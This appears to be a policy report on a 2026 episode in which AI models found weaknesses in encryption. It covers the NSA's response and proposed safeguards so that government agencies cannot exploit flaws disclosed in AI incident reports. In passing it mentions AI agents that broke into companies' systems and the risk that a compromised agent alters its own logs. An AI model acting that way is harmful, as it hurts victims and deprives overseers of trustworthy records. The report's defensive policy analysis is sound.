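A mathematical weakness in a code may be too small to exploit. It might reduce the time needed to break the code from trillions of years to thousands, which would alarm mathematicians but still be too slow to be of practical use. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but had told the government that they plausibly could with enough computing power. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, interviewed experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

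Outsiders have tried to guess which cryptographic methods are weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods that websites and messaging apps use to set up secure connections.

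Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai also quotes, guessed more narrowly that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might be safe for now. He also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, because a new method for quantum computers would not be a significant threat until someone built a powerful enough machine, and the NSA had not mentioned any progress towards one.

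If Valsorda is right, the discovery would be extremely useful to an intelligence agency, which could use it without waiting for a quantum computer. But he was interpreting a short public warning, and nobody with access to the findings has confirmed his guess.

### From private reports to a public warning

The official statements cover only the end of these events. Most of what has been reported about the period before December 2 comes from unnamed sources.

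| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and the government begin private talks about encryption | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research | One anonymous source |
| November | Google brings similar research almost to a standstill | Anonymous sources |
| December 2 | The NSA issues its warning | On the record |
| December 3 | News breaks that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Anonymous sources |
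| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their models found the weaknesses | On the record |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA wants a first look at future findings | Anonymous sources |
| December 8 | The NSA disputes the reports of a requested pause | On the record |

VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration then asked the companies to pause. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

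*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further cryptography research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The newspaper's report dates the request to "recent weeks", which is hard to reconcile with a pause at Anthropic since October, unless the company had stopped before the NSA asked or the sources remembered the dates differently.

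There is separate evidence that OpenAI stopped. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff not to use the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

On December 2 the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators, in accompanying guidance, to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites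 commonly use.

In a second, calmer statement that day, the NSA, CISA and ONCD said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption. Both descriptions can be true if an attack is coming but is not yet practical, or is practical only against a few targets. Still, the difference left businesses unsure how worried to be.

Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's warning the same day. In response, Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption. Within hours, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year also moved 50 bitcoins from each to newer, more secure addresses. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such an NSA warning was "quite rare".

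### How long the government knew first

The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without their discovery dates nobody can calculate the exposure window exactly. If the government learned of the weaknesses during the summer, as VandeHei's account suggests, it knew for roughly 10 to 23 weeks before warning the public.

The window continues after the warning until people replace the encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a deadline of the end of June 2027 for their own systems, 30 weeks after the warning. The window for their slowest systems would then last between 40 and 53 weeks in total. Most organisations have fewer engineers and will probably take longer.

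These figures overstate the delay if the summer talks were about general progress and the companies found the weaknesses in the autumn. Some delay was also reasonable, because officials had to check the mathematics and prepare advice. An early warning without a plan might have prompted rival states to look for the weaknesses before anyone could replace the encryption.

The NSA does not seem to have tried to prolong the process. VandeHei writes that it issued the warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were already spreading online, and The Information had reported OpenAI's change of course two days earlier. The NSA may have been willing to give up a valuable secret, or it may have realised that the secret was about to come out anyway.

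### A first look for the codebreakers

The NSA is now considering rules for future discoveries, according to a Reuters report that appeared as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two anonymous sources described three possible rules:

- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking research.
- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
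- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.

The agency has shown the proposals to AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be legally binding, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. A first-look rule would give the country's main code-breaking agency access first. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography, and Moran's bill would also send AI reports to Commerce first.

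How dangerous this would be depends on whether the NSA had a deadline for sharing each finding. If it had to tell NIST within a week, NIST could start replacing a weak standard almost immediately. Without one, the NSA could decide on its own when to tell anyone, as its director did with software flaws before 2010.

The proposal would also make others in the United States less likely to find the same weakness, because fewer researchers would have permission to look and commercial models would refuse to help the rest. This would help any weakness the NSA kept for spying stay usable longer.

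Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the administration's task force on AI. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced his selection. Clayton may well be the best-informed person for the job, but his appointment means the official leading AI policy also oversees the agency that would benefit most from keeping a weakness secret.

### Altman's defence and the NSA's reply

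OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended government control on a podcast on December 6. He called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. He said the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about "who sees what when".

Altman's statement matters partly because he made it on the record. He did not confirm the details of the Reuters report, but he said the government had already taken charge of who can see these discoveries. His support is weaker evidence that the policy is wise, because OpenAI needs officials' goodwill to release its models, and a rule that binds every American company puts it at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone while its competitors carried on.

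The NSA did not respond to Reuters before publication. On December 8 it disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That statement could be true even if the NSA had asked companies to stop one narrow kind of research, which is a tiny part of their work. Reuters, Axios and *The New York Times* all reported a request, although their unnamed sources may overlap. A request seems likely, but nobody has published a document that would settle the matter.

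### Whether a pause makes anyone safer

Critics of the restrictions doubt they can work. The headline of *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026), as shared online, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in the same statement that announced tighter limits on their own models.

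*Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) describes a concern that a US slowdown would put foreign AI companies ahead. Security clearances would make this worse if they excluded many of the foreign researchers in American laboratories. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. It tried to control the use and export of strong encryption software in the 1990s and eventually failed.

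The disagreement about a pause depends largely on how likely a hostile state is to steal American research. Suppose American researchers have a 30% chance of finding another weakness next year, and a hostile state has a 10% chance of finding it independently. If the Americans pause, only the hostile state can find it, and its chance is still 10%. But if the hostile state also has a 50% chance of stealing whatever the Americans find, continuing the research adds up to 15 percentage points to its chance of getting the weakness (0.3 × 0.5). A pause would then cut that chance by more than half.

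Stopping the research to reduce the risk of theft might still do more harm than good, because the American discovery would also have let defenders start replacing the encryption. The Reuters sources did not give the NSA's estimate of that risk. Better laboratory security would reduce it without stopping the research, and the companies say they have already improved theirs.

VandeHei thinks the government's handling of the problem looks like "smart, proactive thinking". Based on what is public, that fairly describes the warning. The restrictions are harder to judge without knowing who would see the findings and what they could do with them.

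### Disclosure, retention or both

Most of what the government did in 2026 fits disclosure, retention (keeping a flaw for possible use) or both.

| Act | Basis | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the public about weak encryption | On the record | Disclosure |
| Telling operators to remove weak methods | On the record | Disclosure |
| Withdrawing Anthropic's models until it blocked a bypass | On the record | Disclosure |
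| Keeping the terms of pre-release testing secret | Press report | Retention |
| Seeking a first look at future findings | Anonymous sources | Retention |
| Asking companies to pause research | Anonymous sources; disputed by the NSA | Both |
| Keeping the affected methods and techniques secret | On the record | Both |
| Briefing Britain's cybersecurity agency | On the record | Both |

The NSA's public warning is the best evidence of its good faith. An agency that wanted to exploit the weak encryption for as long as possible would not tell system owners to remove it. Foreign governments can read the warning too, so American spies will probably lose some access.

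Disclosing a weakness in encryption need not end a government's ability to exploit it, because new encryption does not protect old messages. The NSA pointed out that adversaries are collecting encrypted information so they can decrypt it later, and American agencies can do the same.

The pause is also ambiguous, because it would keep dangerous work away from Chinese spies but could leave the NSA as the only American organisation still doing it. The reported plan for a small team coordinating with the agency fits either explanation. So does keeping the technical details secret, since publishing them would help every attacker.

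The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and said it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their AI found the flaws behind NSA warning* (Constantin, 2026). The briefing let a second government advise its own citizens and provided some outside confirmation. But the centre is part of GCHQ, so the briefing also gave the information to another organisation that both defends networks and breaks codes.

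### Why nobody outside can tell

No public evidence shows that an American agency used any of these discoveries to attack or spy on anyone, but such use would be very hard to detect. A hacker who breaks into a computer may leave traces in its logs, whereas an agency that has already intercepted a message can decrypt it on its own machines without the sender or recipient noticing.

Security researchers also cannot check whether spies have exploited a weakness in a particular method, because they don't know which method it is. They cannot compare the timing either, because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret and the government has not said when it received the reports. The findings might have gone through the American equities process, but its individual decisions are secret.

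Another possibility is that the NSA had nothing to use yet. If an attack needs an enormous amount of computing power, as VandeHei's account suggests, the agency may have received a promising idea that would take months of further work. It employs many mathematicians and could continue that work in secret while the companies paused, though nobody has reported that it did.

Even a leaked document showing that the NSA could read the affected traffic would not prove that it had exploited a company's report, because the weaknesses existed before the report and the agency's own mathematicians might have found them years ago.

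## Safeguards for AI incident reporting laws

A state can use a company's report for attacks only if the report contains usable detail, describes a flaw that lasts, arrives before the flaw is fixed, and reaches an offensive unit that is allowed to exploit it. Legislators can try to prevent each of these conditions. Some safeguards also make reports less useful to the people defending hospitals and banks, so a good law has to weigh that loss against the protection they give.

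### Sending the details after the fix

In a staged system, a developer sends a short alert soon after discovering a problem, and the technical details once there is a fix. A hacker who obtained the alert would learn little from it, and the details would be much less useful once the fix existed. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar arrangement, but their reason is that writing a thorough report can interfere with stopping the incident.

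For the imaginary X-ray program, a good alert would give the product's name, how serious the flaw is, whether anyone is exploiting it, and advice such as "disconnect the program from the internet until there is an update". The law could keep detail out of the alert by having companies choose from broad categories instead of writing a description. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend such categories, each broad enough to cover several incidents, to protect privacy.

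The drawback is that government defenders know less during an attack. If thieves are already downloading X-rays and a clinic cannot disconnect the program, an engineer needs to know exactly which requests to block. The law could therefore let officials demand details early when serious harm is imminent.

Even a good alert may reveal too much. An analyst who learns that the X-ray program has a serious flaw might find the missing password check in an afternoon, and AI models are making such searches easier. A developer might also never finish the fix, so the law needs a deadline for releasing the details, such as 90 days after the alert.

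Investigators also need the evidence to survive until they can examine it. EU law requires logs from some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short to catch an attacker who compromises an agent gradually. They also warn that a compromised agent could alter its own logs, so they want records that at least reveal tampering.

### A recipient that companies trust

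Reports are less likely to reach an offensive unit if they go to a civilian office with no intelligence role. Companies may also tell such an office more, and the best evidence for this comes from aviation.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the wording of such instructions confused its crews. Linda Connell, who later ran the national reporting system, recalls in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview for the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

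The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one receiving them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976. It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects the people who report:

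1. The pilot fills in a form with a detachable strip for identifying details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. If the FAA later learns of the same mistake from another source, the pilot can show the receipt. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot meets certain other conditions.

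The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them for enforcement, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names included. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The change of recipient may not explain all of this success, because the FAA strengthened pilots' protection from penalties at about the same time. A trusted recipient is also not always enough to secure participation. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of 800 companies had joined it.

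Denmark provides a cleaner test, because the recipient of the reports stayed the same. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal the contents of the reports it received. By 1998 it was getting half as many as in 1996, and accident investigators had stopped sending it supplementary information, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). Parliament changed the law in 2001, making reporting compulsory but guaranteeing confidentiality and freedom from punishment to people who reported, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Breaching that confidentiality is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

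Dekker and Laursen, who study safety reporting, describe the same pattern more widely. People file many more reports when a system becomes confidential, and can stop filing altogether when a court case threatens to expose them. The US Congress accepted a similar argument when it let the FAA protect safety data that airlines share voluntarily from disclosure. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022) quotes Congress's reasoning that secrecy would deprive the public of nothing, because the public was not getting the information anyway.

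If AI companies distrusted the recipient of their reports, they would probably react much as pilots did. A compulsory law would prevent them from staying silent, but they could still write as little as possible. The comparison is imperfect because pilots feared punishment, whereas an AI company with foreign customers may be more afraid of what spies would do with its report. No study has measured how that fear affects reporting.

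Removing names from reports is also a much weaker safeguard for AI flaws than for pilots' mistakes. An anonymous report that a program shows X-rays without a password is as useful to a hacker as a signed one. Removing the product's name would help, but then nobody could warn the clinics that use it. There are also so few leading AI developers that readers could often guess which one had written a report.

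The main drawback of a separate civilian office is that it would lack expertise. If VandeHei is right that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them, the office would have to hire people from the NSA or borrow them. Borrowed experts would take what they learned back to their old jobs, so that knowledge could reach the NSA even if no document left the office.

### A ban that travels with the report

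A ban on offensive use would address the fourth condition, permission, by forbidding agencies to use a report to spy, commit sabotage or break into anyone's system. Critics of Europe's Cyber Resilience Act asked for such a ban but did not get one.

A ban on exploiting reported flaws would hinder intelligence agencies but not defenders. Suppose a report describes a flaw in a messaging app that a terrorist group uses. The agency tracking the group could not exploit that flaw and would have to find another way in. That is a real loss, but the agency would be no worse off than if the company had never filed the report. The ban would only deny it an advantage that came from forcing the company to report.

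The ban should apply to everyone who later receives the information, including contractors and foreign governments. It should also cover anything derived from the report. Otherwise an official could read about the missing password check and tell a colleague to "take another look at that X-ray program", and the colleague would find the flaw without seeing the report.

Strict rules on sharing can make officials afraid to pass on even harmless warnings. The law can reduce this problem by restricting warnings less than technical details. A hospital association needs to know that its members should disconnect a program, but usually doesn't need instructions for attacking it.

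### A deadline for warning the people at risk

A duty to warn shortens the time before a flaw is fixed. Within a few days of receiving a report, the government would have to make sure that the product's maker and any other AI developers whose models shared the flaw knew about it. Users would be warned when the fix came out, or by a set date if it was late.

*Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) proposes that Congress write the equities process into law and have agencies tell the affected software's maker about a flaw by default. The government would not also tell the public, because the aim is to secure software while revealing as little as possible that has irreplaceable value for operations. The proposal covers flaws that agencies find, but the same default would suit flaws that companies report.

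Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies. A duty to warn would be better, since an agency that wanted to exploit a flaw could choose not to use that power.

In aviation, warnings can work even when the sender cannot order anyone to act. Pilots told NASA that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA issued an alert, the complaints reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually moved its mirrors. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts of various kinds.

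A deadline for warnings could sometimes do harm. Police watching a hacker might need a few days before a warning scares the hacker away, so the law could allow a short delay with written reasons. A weakness in encryption would need a longer deadline because many products may share it. Repeated extensions would defeat the purpose of a deadline, so the law should limit their number.

### Logs, counts and audits

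A log of who opened each report and what they copied makes the other safeguards harder to break in secret, as long as someone independent reads it. The log does not directly block any of the five conditions.

Gaudion (2024) argues in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* that the American equities process has no way to ensure that agencies follow the rules, and no penalty if they do not. Few congressional staff have the technical knowledge to question the annual report. When Gaudion finished the article in April 2024, she could not find any of the public summaries that the law required. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since published figures for fiscal year 2023.

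Gaudion wants the inspector general of the intelligence community, who can see secret files, to audit the process. Her four proposed reviews would check whether the required reports exist, count the flaws, compare how agencies decide what to submit, and add up what agencies spend buying flaws. The count would cover how many flaws agencies kept and why, how many they excluded from review, and how often the board reversed a decision. She would also move the secretariat from the NSA to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

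An AI reporting law could require similar counts, such as how many reports described unfixed flaws, how many of those went to intelligence agencies, and how long the makers waited for a warning. Publishing yearly totals would reveal little to an attacker, but Congress could use them to spot a sudden rise in delayed warnings and investigate.

Auditors could examine a random sample of reports instead of all of them. Suppose the government receives 200 reports a year and an agency misuses five. An auditor who examines 40 at random has about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the auditor recognises misuse only half the time, the chance of catching any of it falls to about 41%. That might deter a careful official, but an agency determined to exploit a very valuable flaw might accept the risk.

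Inspectors general can recommend changes but usually cannot order them, and the president can dismiss them. Gaudion wants the equities process to be based on an executive order because she thinks a statute would soon become outdated. She may be right about the details of the process, but a ban on offensive use belongs in a statute, because a president could revoke an order as soon as it became inconvenient.

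### Storage and deletion

Rules about who may read a report don't stop foreign spies from stealing it. The recipient should therefore encrypt technical details, store them separately from ordinary records, and delete them once most users have installed the fix. NASA's aviation safety reporting program similarly limits what can be stolen by returning the strip that identifies the person who filed the report.

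Deleting incident reports makes it harder to study patterns years later. The government can keep a summary that would not help an attacker and require the company to keep the full record for investigators. The company already has most of that information, so this adds little risk.

Copies of a report could survive in backups or at other agencies, which is another reason the deletion rule should apply to every copy. The government should keep the access log much longer than the report. Otherwise an agency could exploit a flaw described in the report, delete the report on schedule and leave inspectors with nothing to examine.

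### The case for a powerful recipient

Some people would consider many of these safeguards dangerous. If an AI system is helping someone attack the power grid, a government cannot wait for a civilian office to work out who it is allowed to contact.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives the most developed version of this argument. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write a "national security case", a document explaining, with evidence, why the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident. For instance, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a beginner attack critical infrastructure, then discover someone using it to plan an attack on an electricity substation.

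The developer would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the causes with extensive access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their security.

Ortega bases these powers on rules for other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. Quick action can matter a great deal, as it did on September 11, 2001, when the FAA closed American airspace within about an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center.

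AI systems probably did not yet threaten national security when Ortega wrote the paper. The argument is stronger now that AI agents have broken into companies' computer systems and models have found weaknesses in encryption.

Arnold and Llerena add that a report is only as useful as the action it leads to. If it stays in a state office with little authority, the company has done the work of writing it but the public gets almost no benefit. They therefore want reports to reach the federal government and, in selected cases, close allies.

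These are good arguments for speed, expertise and the power to act, but they do not require giving hackers the details of unfixed flaws. Ortega's suggested first notice briefly covers what happened, what harm it did and how the developer responded. Ortega also borrows rules from civilian regulators, investigators and health officials, not from codebreakers. Ortega would let the agency order security improvements. This would make stockpiling harder, because the agency could make every developer fix a bypass that worked on several models.

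Giving investigators access to a powerful model is riskier because they could use it to search for new flaws in other companies' products. The law could require investigators to work on the developer's computers, keep a record of their requests and investigate only the reported incident.

| Safeguard | Condition it blocks | Effect on defence | Does it survive the opposing case? |
|---|---|---|---|
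| Details after the fix | Usable detail; arrival before the fix | Less help during an attack | Yes, with an exception for emergencies |
| Separate civilian recipient | Reaching an offensive unit | Less expertise | Only if the office has skilled staff and real authority |
| Ban on offensive use | Permission to use the flaw | None | Yes |
| Limits on onward sharing | Reaching an offensive unit; permission | Can slow warnings | For technical details, but not for warnings |
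| Duty to warn | A long useful life | Helps | Yes |
| Logs and audits | None directly | Some paperwork | Yes |
| Secure storage and deletion | Reaching a foreign offensive unit by theft | Less material for later research | Yes, if companies keep the originals |

### Why a ban is hard to enforce

An agency that exploited a reported flaw would do so in secret. If inspectors asked about it, the agency could claim that its own researchers had already found the flaw. That claim might well be true, since different people often discover the same flaw.

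Inspectors could compare dates to help test the claim. The access log would show when the agency first saw the report, and the equities process should have a record of when the agency first submitted the flaw. If the agency's earliest record came a day after it read the report, inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious. This test would not work for flaws the agency kept out of the equities process, unless the law required it to keep dated records of those too.

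A foreign clinic could not enforce the ban in practice, because it would probably never learn who broke in or how. Enforcement would depend on inspectors, congressional committees and employees willing to report their own agency. Criminal penalties like Denmark's might make officials more careful, but prosecutors work for the same government and may be reluctant to expose an intelligence operation.

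A national security exemption could also cancel the ban. Intelligence agencies would describe nearly everything they do as protecting national security, so the exemption would cover almost any offensive use. Because EU law leaves national security to the member states, an EU ban might bind the office that receives a report but not the same country's intelligence agency.

Legislators can narrow an exemption by listing the specific defensive uses it allows and requiring any later exception to name the ban. Government lawyers could still write a secret opinion that the ban does not apply to a particular operation, so blocking several of the conditions that make misuse possible is safer than relying on a ban alone. For example, an agency that never receives the details of an incident has less to misuse, even if its lawyers decide the ban does not apply.

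### Reporting the same flaw to rival states

One country's safeguards do not bind another. Suppose a company sells an AI program in China, Europe and the United States and finds an unfixed flaw that nobody has exploited. It would have two days to tell China's industry ministry. Under Moran's bill, it would have seven days to report the flaw if it counted as reportable activity. It would not have to report the flaw in Europe until someone exploited it. China's government would therefore know first, and American limits on use would not restrict what it did with the information.

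If a rival already has the details of the flaw, American defenders need them quickly, which justifies an exception to the rule on staged reports. Some American officials would probably also see this as a reason to exploit the flaw, but the ban on offensive use should stay because breaking into Chinese clinics would not protect American ones.

A duty to warn makers about flaws can also inform other governments. If a maker sells in China, it has two days to tell the Chinese ministry about a flaw the American government reports to it, which gives China a chance to attack before a fix is ready. Not telling the maker would usually be worse, because the flaw would stay open to anyone who found it. But the American government should find out where the maker has to report, so that it can warn the most exposed users first.

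Sidhu and colleagues point out that different definitions of an incident create friction because they determine companies' legal obligations. They propose a standard reporting template, which would save companies work. But if governments built the template by combining all their questions, it could spread the most intrusive country's demands to every other country. A safer template would have a short common alert and leave technical details to a separate form that each country had to justify.

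Allies could go further and accept a single shared report for each incident. The EU's AI Act requires confidentiality agreements for sharing information with other countries, and these agreements should include the ban on offensive use as well as a promise of secrecy.

### Redrafting the Moran bill

Moran's U.S. House bill could include most of these safeguards without losing its main purpose. It already allows incomplete first reports with supplements later, so staged reporting would be a small change. A developer could leave out the details needed to reproduce an unfixed flaw until a fix was available or 90 days had passed, unless the Secretary of Commerce needed them to prevent imminent harm.

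The use clause needs more work. Simply adding a ban to the bill's list of restrictions would fail, because the same paragraph provides that nothing in it may limit an agency's response to a national security risk. A redraft has to replace that provision. The new use clause could read:

1. Agencies may use a report only to protect systems, warn people at risk, investigate the reported incident or enforce this Act.
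2. No agency may use a report, or anything derived from it, to enter a system without its owner's permission, collect intelligence or cause damage. A national security purpose does not create an exception.
3. An agency that exploits a flaw described in a report must prove to the inspector general that it knew of the flaw beforehand, or that people without access to the report found it.

A new sharing clause would replace the Secretary's present broad discretion. It could read:

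1. The Secretary may send a warning to anyone who needs it to protect a system. The warning must omit details that would let a reader reproduce the flaw.
2. The Secretary may share those details only with people who need them for a use that this Act permits. Intelligence and military agencies must wait until 30 days after a fix becomes available.
3. The Secretary may give the details to named defensive staff sooner if an attack is imminent or under way, or if a foreign government will receive them before the fix. The Secretary must tell the inspector general within 24 hours.
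4. Within 72 hours of receiving a report, the Secretary must make sure that the product's maker knows about the flaw. The Secretary may delay this once, for up to seven days, and must give the inspector general written reasons.
5. Every restriction in this Act binds each later recipient.

The 30-day wait gives slow users time to install the fix before more agencies learn the details. The exception for defensive staff is the most dangerous part, because the NSA could choose staff who work closely with its hackers. But without it, the law could leave American hospitals undefended against an attack that a foreign government already knew how to carry out.

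### One report under both texts

Suppose an AI developer's unreleased model finds the missing password check in the X-ray program on day 0. Another company makes the program and does not know about the flaw. Clinics in many countries use it, including one that treats a foreign minister. Assume that the model's hacking ability is reportable and that the Secretary reads the present bill broadly, so the developer must describe the flaw.

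| Day | Under the present bill | Under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The developer reports the flaw in full | The developer sends a short alert |
| 8 | The Secretary shares the report with an intelligence agency | The Secretary warns American clinics to disconnect the program |
| 10 | The agency can start downloading the foreign minister's X-rays | The maker learns of the flaw from the developer, at the Secretary's request |
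| 12 | The flaw remains open | The maker tells China's ministry, if it sells there; American defensive staff may already have the details |
| 40 | The flaw remains open | The maker releases the update |
| 61 | The flaw remains open | The slowest clinics install the update |
| 70 | The flaw remains open | Other intelligence and military staff may receive the details |

Under the present bill, a responsible developer might still warn the maker, and the equities process might lead the government to do so, but the bill requires neither to. If the maker found the flaw by itself on day 365 and needed 30 days to fix it, the update would come out on day 395, 388 days after the government learned of the flaw. Under the redraft, the government would learn of the flaw's existence 33 days before the update came out and 54 days before the slowest clinics installed it.

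Under the redraft, the NSA could still misuse the report. If the maker had to report to China, defensive staff at the NSA could have the full details about four weeks before the update. Until then, only the ban on use and the fear of an audit would keep the flaw from the agency's hackers.

The NSA might not need the details to find the flaw. The Defense Department runs hospitals, so it could receive the warning on day 8, and an NSA analyst who saw the program's name could start looking. If the NSA recorded the missing password check as its own discovery on day 9, it would have to convince the inspector general that the timing was a coincidence.
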